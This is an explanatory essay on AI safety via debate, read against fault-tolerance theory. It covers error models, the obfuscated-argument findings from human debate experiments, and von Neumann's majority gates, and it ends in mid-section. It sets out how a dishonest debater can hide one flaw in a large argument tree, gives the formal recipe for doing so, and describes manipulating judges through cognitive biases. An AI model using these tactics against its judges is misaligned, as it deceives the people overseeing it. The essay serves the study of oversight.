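# Independent errors in fault tolerance and correlated, adaptive errors in AI debate

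## How debates and faulty circuits are compared

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which of them wins. Fault tolerance is the older study of how to build machines that compute correctly even when some of their parts fail. A long argument, like a large circuit, consists of many small steps, any of which can go wrong, and in both cases the goal is to make the whole more reliable than its steps. Fault tolerance has theorems showing how this can be done, but most of them hold only for certain patterns of error. They may not apply to debate, because a debater has some control over where the errors occur.

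### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob in this literature, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so a system that trains by playing against copies of itself, as Go programs do, has an incentive to expose its opponent's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to settle case by case.

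"AI safety via debate" first illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out the beaches, the weather and the case for Hawaii. The full reason for an answer is a tree of arguments, in which claims split into subclaims until each leaf is simple enough for the judge. This tree is far too large for anyone to read, so a debate follows one path down it. Each debater steers towards the point where the other is weakest, and the judge rules on the leaf they reach. If both sides play well, that leaf is evidence about the whole tree, much as the score of a single game can tell an amateur which of two Go professionals is stronger.

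Counting primes is a more exact example of the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number x and how many there are up to x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false, and Bob picks one that he says is false. Alice then gives the count up to the midpoint of that half, Bob again picks a side, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. If x has 100 binary digits, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to check, but the debate takes only about 100 steps. The judge adds and subtracts counts along the way and tests one number for primality.

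The general result comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded in the same way, however long it runs. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play yields the correct answer. The proof is short. Alice wins a debate of n moves if she has a first move such that, for every reply of Bob's, she has a further move, and so on until H accepts:

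∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE takes this form, with n polynomial in the length of q. Without debaters, the judge can solve only the problems in P, which have polynomial-time algorithms. If one debater makes one move, the judge can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and the conditions are strong. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and H never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may need to simulate an exponential number of steps. Experiments with language models have had more modest aims. According to the survey in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy, in which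 a single model argues its case to the judge, when the decisive evidence is in a passage the judge cannot see, but the gains are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

### Gates, wires and steps

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in one or a few bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Wires carry the bits from gate to gate, never in a loop, and the last gate's output is the circuit's answer. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (Pippenger and McCann, 2007) distinguishes a failure, which is a gate not doing its job, from an error, which is a value on a wire that differs from what the wire would carry if nothing had failed. One failure can cause errors on every wire downstream, or it can do no harm. For example, an AND gate that correctly receives a 0 on one input outputs 0 even if its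 other input is wrong. Von Neumann's founding theorem is that a reliable circuit can be built from gates that fail independently and rarely enough.

In a debate, the counterpart of a gate is a step, an inference from some subclaims to another. A wire corresponds to a subclaim and carries its truth value, and the output corresponds to the verdict on the original claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the match literal by running a debate on a circuit. Alice writes down a value for every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, the output Alice claims for it and the values on its two input wires, a total of log₂(size) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one gate in her list must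 be wrong, so Bob always wins if he can find it. In a second version, the debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which wire to follow down, as they would follow a path down the argument tree, until they reach a single input bit that the judge can look up.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. In fault tolerance, an engineer draws the circuit and something else, usually chance, decides which gates fail, whereas in a debate the person drawing the circuit may be the one lying. A debate also has two kinds of mistake, a false step that Alice writes down and a wrong ruling by the judge who checks a step, while a circuit has only one. The proofs above tolerate any number of false steps, wherever Alice puts them, as long as Bob can find one, but they tolerate no wrong rulings.

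### Five error models

Irving and colleagues suggest using the majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, as a remedy for people who believe what they want to hear. Suppose that nine judges vote on each step and each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong. How often the majority is wrong depends on which of the following models holds, listed from least to most severe.

| Error model | What limits the errors | How often the majority of nine is wrong |
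|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors | each vote is wrong with probability 10%, whatever the others do | 0.09% |
| Random places, adversary's values | each vote falls under an adversary's control with probability 10%, independently | at most 0.09% |
| Correlated errors, fixed error rate | each vote is wrong with probability 10%, with any dependence between votes | anywhere from 0% to 18% |
| Bounded number, placed anywhere | at most k votes are wrong | never for k up to 4; at the adversary's will from 5 |
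| Adaptive placement | at most k votes are wrong, and the adversary picks them late | depends on which votes the judge reads |

With independent errors, the majority fails when five or more votes are wrong. There are 126 ways to choose five votes out of nine, and each has probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, so the probability of exactly five wrong votes is 0.083%. Six to nine wrong votes add another 0.006%. The total, 0.089%, is less than a hundredth of a single vote's 10% error rate.

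Debate theory sometimes also assumes that errors are independent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a judgement oracle, a formal stand-in for the human judge, that gives random answers to single questions. Its answers are independent of one another even when the question is repeated. In the protocol the paper studies, the judge settles a dispute about a probability by asking the oracle the same question many times and averaging the answers. Averaging would not remove an error that recurred every time the question was asked. The protocol does guard against debaters manipulating its random draw. Each debater contributes a random number, and the fractional part of the sum determines the draw, so neither can control it alone.

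Pippenger and McCann also consider an adversary who cannot choose where faults strike. Faults strike gates at random and independently, and the adversary then looks at the inputs and all the struck gates and decides which of those gates fail. For nine votes this makes no difference, because the adversary's best strategy is to flip every vote that is struck. In a deeper circuit it can matter, because two random failures sometimes cancel out and the adversary can prevent that. Pippenger and McCann see the model as some insurance against the fact that real failures are never exactly equally likely or fully independent. They also allow for manufacturing faults, which give the adversary permanent control of a part.

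Suppose each of the nine judges still errs 10% of the time, but their errors are no longer independent. If they all share one blind spot, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and the majority does no better than a single judge. The majority can also do worse than a single judge. Suppose that whenever any votes are wrong, exactly five are, chosen at random each time, and let q be the probability of such an event. A given vote is among the five with probability 5/9, so its error rate is (5/9)q. Setting this to 10% gives q = 18%. The majority is wrong in every such event, so it errs almost twice as often as a single judge. No other pattern of errors can make the majority wrong more often, because the average number of wrong votes is 0.9 and a wrong majority requires at least five, which limits its error rate to 0.9/5, or 18%. This argument is Markov's inequality. *How many classifiers do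 we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, in which a majority's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members. The factor of two cannot be improved without further assumptions.

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues observed in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* that dependence can also help. If exactly one of nine votes is wrong on 90% of questions, a random one each time, and none is wrong on the rest, each vote has an error rate of 10% but the majority is never wrong. Testing the judges one at a time therefore gives an error rate of 10% in all of these cases and shows very little about the panel.

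Measuring correlations between pairs of judges is an improvement, but it can still mislead. When all nine fail together, the correlation between two votes is 1. When five fail at a time, two given votes are both wrong with probability 0.18 × (5/9) × (4/8) = 0.05, so the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. The second case has the lower correlation but the higher failure rate. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that a large set of votes with pairwise correlation λ behaves like 1/λ independent ones, derived by knowingly applying the central limit theorem where it doesn't strictly hold. The rule helps explain why the hundredth judge adds little when λ is 0.1, but it would rank the two nine-vote cases in the wrong order.

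When the limit is on the number of errors, the outcome doesn't depend on probability. If all nine judges would vote correctly, an adversary can always change the majority verdict by flipping five votes, but never by flipping only four. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on a condition of this kind. Its theorems concern ε-robust circuits, whose output stays the same even if someone corrupts a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers.

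With adaptive errors, it also matters when the adversary chooses which votes to flip. Suppose the adversary can flip four of the nine votes, and the judge saves effort by reading only three, drawn at random, and following their majority. An adversary who must choose the four votes before the draw succeeds if the judge draws at least two of them, which happens in 34 of the 84 possible draws, or 40%. An adversary who can wait until after the draw succeeds every time by flipping just two of the three drawn votes.

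Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment measured how much a lying debater gains from being able to adapt. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing them. The pixels were always genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which to show. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could choose one during the game. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

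### An argument of a thousand steps

A majority vote can be right even when a few votes are wrong, but many arguments are conjunctive, meaning that the conclusion holds only if every step holds. In a conjunctive argument with 1,000 steps and nine votes on each, even if errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 majorities are right is only 0.99911 to the power 1,000, or about 41%. Adding votes quickly reduces the risk. With 21 votes per step, a majority is wrong about 1.4 times in a million, and the whole argument fails in roughly 0.14% of cases.

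Extra votes protect an argument much less against an adversary than against random errors. With nine votes per step, an adversary can overturn a sound argument with five wrong votes out of 9,000, or 0.056%, if all five fall on the same step. Random errors at a rate of 10% would scatter about 900 wrong votes over the argument. With 21 votes per step, the adversary needs eleven out of 21,000, or 0.052%. Going from nine to 21 votes per step cuts random failures from 59% to 0.14% but barely changes the share of votes an adversary must control.

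A false argument passes only if five of the nine judges err on a false step. Suppose 999 steps are true and one is false. If the judges err independently, they accept the false step about once in 1,100 tries. But a debater who writes the argument can get it accepted without controlling the votes, by finding a question on which five of the judges are already mistaken and resting the argument on it.

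### Knowing and blind placement

A dishonest debater can deliberately put a false step where it expects the judge to get it wrong. The digit experiment illustrates this on a small scale. When the six-pixel judge was shown random pixels, it misread 40.6% of the digits, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely. When the liar had to commit to a claim in advance, it won only 11.1% of debates, and its wins were concentrated where the judge was weakest, on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this concentration is an artefact of the rules, which allowed only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark area where an 8 would have been white. The liar could also run unlimited trials against the judge itself, which nobody can do with a human judge.

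Human judges can be exploited too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases: relying on whatever information comes first, preferring length, trusting jargon, or overlooking fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but the effect was not statistically significant for any single bias. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the figure describes selected manipulations rather than typical ones. A debater trained to win would also select for manipulations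 that work. The manipulation helped whichever side used it, honest or not, so the study shows that judges can be moved by something other than the evidence, but not how often a liar would beat an honest opponent who used the same tricks.

Blind placement can work even when the judge makes no errors. The debater chooses a decomposition in which some step is false and nobody, including the debater, can tell which. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simple case in which Alice answers every subquestion, exactly one answer is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can check every step, which loses all the work saved by following a single path, or he can guess. If there are 1,000 steps, a guess finds the false one with probability 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and correctly rules for Alice. Taking nine hundred votes on that step would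 not help, because the judge's ruling on it is already correct.

A dishonest debater can cause this on purpose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes one who splits an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for either side. This produces an obfuscated argument, a pattern first seen in debates between people. The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and so would find the flaw.

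How much a liar gains by putting errors where her opponent can't see them depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 50 do, one false subclaim among the 50 is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by picking at random. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 subclaims must be false, so a random pick has a better than 1 in 4 chance of finding one, even though Bob still doesn't know where they are. The general form of this difference is stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only a little.

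## Human debates in which nobody could find the flaw

The evidence for obfuscated arguments came from debates between people, not language models. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates between human experts in front of judges who knew much less than they did. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the reasoning with the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson. She has an incentive to be lazy and wrong, and an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if laypeople graded it. Rules that make human experts honest might therefore also work for training AI systems.

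### Physics questions for lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One is about whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The team looked for questions that the debaters understood well, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single decisive argument could settle.

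At first the researchers planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing or only a single explanation. They gave this up partly because the workers rushed, but mainly because debates still failed when the judges were clever, well motivated and spent about an hour on them. The team switched to a simpler target: judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Until the debates met it, the researchers would look for what was going wrong, fix the rules and try again. This approach found problems quickly but produced few statistics.

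### Repairs to the rules

In the early debates, each side wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or answer a different one, and the judge soon lost track of which objections still stood. Barnes and colleagues therefore imposed a structure called recursive debate, which follows one path down an argument tree. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the last round, which should concern something small, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

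The dishonest debater exploited ambiguity in the short statements. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could wait to see which step was attacked, then choose the reading that made that step true.

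The team's remedy was cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement, so the copy has no access to the later debate. If the copies give the same reading of the statement, the flaw stays in one place and the honest debater can point to it. If their readings differ, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In terms of the error models above, cross-examination stops the dishonest debater from adapting. People can't be copied, so the human version relied on going back and replaying the debate, or on a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

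By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano reported on the next round of work in *Debate update*, the team had also changed how it chose judges. Candidates had to answer all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This excluded both careless judges and people who could have answered the debate questions themselves.

A dishonest debater could stall by steering the debate back to the same question so that it never ended. To discourage this, another rule made debaters lose a small part of their score each time they chose the next topic. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions to reach it and make up for them by winning, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find. The rule depends on the honest debater knowing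 which topics lead to the mistake.

Probabilities required two more changes. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards the debater whose number turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this method of judging with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the true probability. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true and 7.6 bits less when it is false, for an average loss of 0.12 bits.

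The other change made answers conditional on earlier answers. Suppose the dishonest debater's conclusion needs both A and B. The honest debater knows that they can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a probability of 50%, scoring without this change would treat the two dependent errors as independent and leave a 25% chance that both A and B are true. Under the revised rule, she gives A 50%, and then gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true, which leaves no chance that both are true.

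### The argument nobody could refute

In August 2020, Barnes and her colleagues still thought the debater with the better answer should win, if that debater understood why it was better and had practised a little. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to succeed. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes for the final round.

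An early warning came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

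Barnes and colleagues also worked out a counting version of the problem. In the prime-counting debate of 2018, Bob can always tell which half of the range has the false count. In their version, both debaters can count exactly only over small intervals and have to estimate over large ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. She adds four to her estimate for each half, two for each quarter and one for each eighth, and by then the excess is too small to distinguish from estimation error. If the estimates are good and the debate ends in one of 1,024 small intervals, only about eight of them have a wrong count, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split reaches one of those eight less than 1% of the time.

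The December report's main finding was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The team had no fix. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is too big to search for the few wrong steps, and the most the honest debater can say about any one step is that it has a small chance of being wrong. Theorists had already warned for several years that optimal play might be beyond real debaters. Barnes and Christiano found that people could create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and that it seemed possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such argument trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of each, it is unclear which half contains the mistake.

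Their recipe starts from an answer that the debater must defend, whether or not it is true. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed true. The debater then claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

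An honest opponent has to attack either the subclaim or the implication. If the subclaim is true and she attacks it, the dishonest debater is defending the truth. If the subclaim is false and she attacks the implication, the dishonest debater can assume something false, which makes a false conclusion much easier to reach. An opponent who can't tell whether the subclaim is true picks the wrong target half the time. The dishonest debater then repeats the procedure on whichever claim she attacked.

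### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version of the recipe in which the chances can be calculated exactly. Let F be the false claim to defend, and let A be some proposition with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

(1) A
(2) A ⇒ F

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, (2) is false, and if A is false, (1) is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

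To defend (1), the debater picks another proposition B, also 50% likely, and splits the claim again:

(1.1) B ⇒ A
(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are both true. If A is false, (1.1) is false when B is true, and (1.2) is false when B is false. The debater splits (2) in the same way with a third proposition C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

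The debater's split always gives a true claim two true children and a false claim exactly one false child, so the number of flaws stays at one while the tree doubles in size at every level. Defending A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, which has the same form as the opening move, would be simpler, but B would be false half the time even when A was true. True parts of the tree would then acquire flaws, and after many levels about a third of the leaves would be false, so an opponent would find one almost immediately.

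After d levels the tree has 2ᵈ leaves, one of which is false. A tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, and the dishonest debater needs 1,023 propositions to build it, one for each split. It may be that neither side knows whether these propositions are true. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 922 to have a 90% chance.

Independent errors with the same error rate look almost identical to a judge who makes spot checks:

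| Argument with 1,024 leaves | Chance that a given leaf is false | Chance that 20 random checks find a false leaf | Chance that the whole argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Independent errors | 1 in 1,024 | 1.9% | 37% |
| Obfuscated | 1 in 1,024 | 2.0% | 0% |

The average number of false leaves is one in both of the lower rows. With independent errors, an argument sometimes has two or three flaws, and 37% of the time it has none. The recipe puts exactly one flaw in every argument. Measuring pairwise correlations wouldn't reveal the difference, because the correlation between any two leaves of the obfuscated tree is −1/1,023, which is practically zero. Spot checks also do little to distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one. A judge who starts with a 50% probability that an argument is honest, and then finds 20 true leaves in a row, should raise that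 probability only to 50.5%.

Choosing which leaves to check more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues consider a checker who sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on the previous answers and can talk to Alice without limit. For a ten-level tree of this shape, their bound says that for any such checker with 20 questions, there is some placement of false leaves where its advantage in telling the false argument from a true one is at most 20/1,024, or about 2%, the same as with random checking. The bound assumes that every leaf is a separate question and that human judgement is a black box that can only answer questions.

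Conditional answers let the honest debater state exactly what she knows, but they don't solve her problem here. Going through the leaves in order, she gives the first a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. She gives the second a 1 in 1,023 chance if the first is true, and so on until the last, which must be false if all the others are true. Her probabilities differ from the dishonest debater's by four percentage points or more only on the last 25 leaves. For each of those, she is assuming that at least 999 earlier leaves are all true, which the judge can't confirm without checking them. A judge who checks only the last leaf will find it true 1,023 times out of 1,024.

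### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's other formal example uses RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had published its factors, but quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debate question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, based on a primality test, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and the claim that the lemma implies the test works.

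The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below a number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number by repeating the process. So she can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test.

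Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The lack of any known mistake would then be evidence for the proof but not for the dishonest argument. A judge could also refuse arguments that depend on factoring. One commenter on the post asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof. That seems a fair objection in this case, since Barnes told Filan that the proof is not very long. The example shows how an honest debater can know that an argument is false without being able to locate the flaw, but it doesn't show that honest and dishonest arguments are hard to tell apart.

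### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano rely on the physics trees for that. The judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and nearly every one is correct if it is obfuscated.

An obfuscated argument can't be reliably recognised by its length or by the number of steps that all have to be right, because the two honest trees in the report have the same features. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The other had more than 20 and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, and would have to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

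In the 30-node tree, the two debaters' probabilities for a leaf never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. If an argument depends on 20 leaves and each has an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 44%. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without raising any objection that looks extreme.

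Another possible sign of a dishonest argument is that nobody came to hold the belief because of it. But an honest expert may also have to construct an argument she never used, if she reached her answer by a shortcut she can't explain to a layperson. The same tactic appeared in debates with free text, so the structured rules didn't cause it. Barnes and Christiano are less sure how much it helped there, because dishonest debaters could already use evasion and ambiguity.

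A commenter noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball problem were exactly those that someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter proposed that the honest side start a second debate about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and feeling that one approach will get messy while another will be clean. A judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check that feeling. She replied that an expert's suspicion doesn't matter much unless the expert can explain it to the judge.

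Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, so someone with experience might distrust a long argument about forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and lay judges are in that position for most subjects.

### How much the experiments establish

Barnes and Christiano don't report how many debates used an obfuscated argument, how often the dishonest side won with one, or how judges did on the same questions without them. They say "often" and give a handful of examples. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes answered that they hadn't done so systematically. An outside physicist might have spotted the error in the train track argument in five minutes. Barnes acknowledged to Filan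 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised would get good at making them.

Human experiments could also understate the problem. Barnes suggested that the strategy might be possible for machine-learning models but not come naturally to people. The team's debaters had to invent each subclaim themselves, whereas a model can practise over many thousands of debates and keep whatever wins. These experiments don't establish what trained models actually do, which has to be measured. The logic example is more certain, since anyone can verify it, but it needs a large supply of propositions whose truth neither debater knows. The physics trees are evidence that ordinary topics can provide enough of them, at least for trees of a few dozen nodes.

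### What bounded debaters can establish

The original hope, suggested by the PSPACE and NEXP results, was that debaters could support a conclusion with an argument far too large for anyone to write down. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic for debaters limited to polynomial time. They conclude that a judge of such debaters can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur), the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a randomised polynomial-time checker judges correctly with high probability. MA includes NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

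A commenter on the post suggested that both debaters should write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's. An honest debater could then point to an unsupported sentence and demand support for it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she would expect people to run debate. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, which is the MA limit. And once there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write down their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for mistakes, without any elaborate debate.

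Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with steps a layperson can verify. An expert's concepts summarize a lot of experience, and she may trust them because they have worked before. In principle, she could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that it worked on the first half of the cases she has seen and on the second half, and inviting her opponent to challenge either claim. But both debaters would have to remember how the rule did on every case, which neither people nor models are likely to do. Barnes and Christiano were looking at other ways to supervise this kind of knowledge, in which people would assess the general rules that a model had learned from its data.

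The same difficulty arises in iterated amplification, a related proposal that doesn't involve two debaters. In it, a model learns to imitate a person who can pass subquestions to an earlier version of the model. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. Barnes wrote that without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions, one can't always tell a bad split that led to a wrong answer from a good split that led to a right one.

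Barnes and Christiano allowed that a judge can still trust two kinds of argument when nobody knows where the flaws are. One is an argument small enough that random checking would find a single flaw. The other is a robust argument, whose conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are, as when Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol for arguments that are robust in a similar sense.

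## Theorems that assume faults strike at random places

Fault tolerance began with a method for making any computation survive a few faults, as a robust argument survives a few false steps. The method assumes that chance decides which parts fail. John von Neumann presented it in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, which were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He regarded error as "an essential part of the process", as important to the design of a machine as its logic. He called his treatment unsatisfactory because he thought error should have a thermodynamic theory, which he didn't have.

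In Pippenger and McCann's statement of the theorem, for every error probability δ that the user will accept, there is a failure probability ε such that every circuit has a fault-tolerant counterpart. The counterpart computes the same thing and is wrong with probability at most δ, even though each of its gates fails independently with probability ε. It is deeper than the original by a constant factor. The value of ε depends on δ and on the types of gate available, but not on the size of the circuit, so larger circuits don't need more reliable gates. If a single gate produces the final output, ε can't exceed δ, because no later gate can correct that gate's errors.

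### Copies and majority gates

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of, say, 1,000 wires meant to carry the same bit. He replaced each gate with 1,000 copies, each taking one wire from each input bundle. With this change alone, errors can build up from layer to layer. If 1% of the wires in each of two input bundles are wrong, almost 2% of the copies receive a wrong input, and some of the copies also fail.

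He therefore put a restoring stage after each layer. It splits every wire into three, shuffles the 3,000 ends and feeds them to 1,000 majority gates. Each gate takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

Suppose that each input to a majority gate is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gate itself fails with probability ε, in which case it outputs the opposite of the majority. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

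p′ = (1 − ε)(3p² − 2p³) + ε(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

An error rate of 1/2 always reproduces itself, since a bundle of coin tosses has nothing to restore. To see what happens nearby, write p = 1/2 − x, where x is the advantage over a coin toss. The recursion becomes

x′ = (1 − 2ε)(3x/2 − 2x³)

A small advantage grows if (1 − 2ε) × 3/2 is more than 1, which means ε is less than 1/6. Above 1/6, every advantage shrinks towards zero, however many restoring stages the designer adds.

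The table shows the recursion for gates that fail 1% of the time, starting from wires that are wrong 10% of the time. In the middle column, the three inputs of every majority gate are copies of a single wire half the time and independent otherwise. In the last column, they are always copies of a single wire.

| Restoring stages | Independent inputs | Shared source half the time | Shared source always |
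|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| Many | 1.03% | 2.1% | 50% |

If the three inputs share a source, the majority is wrong whenever the source is, so the 3p² − 2p³ in the recursion becomes p. The first stage then raises the error probability from 0.1 to 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108. Because the gate's own failures add error at every stage, the probability keeps rising toward 1/2, where the output carries no information about the original bit.

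With partial sharing, the wires in the mixed case still settle at an error rate of 2.1%, though the threshold for ε falls from 1/6 to 1/10. But the mixed case assumes that each gate's inputs share a source independently of every other gate's. If instead one cause spoils most of a bundle at once with probability c, the bundle's error rate can't go below c, however many wires it has.

### The step that needs independence

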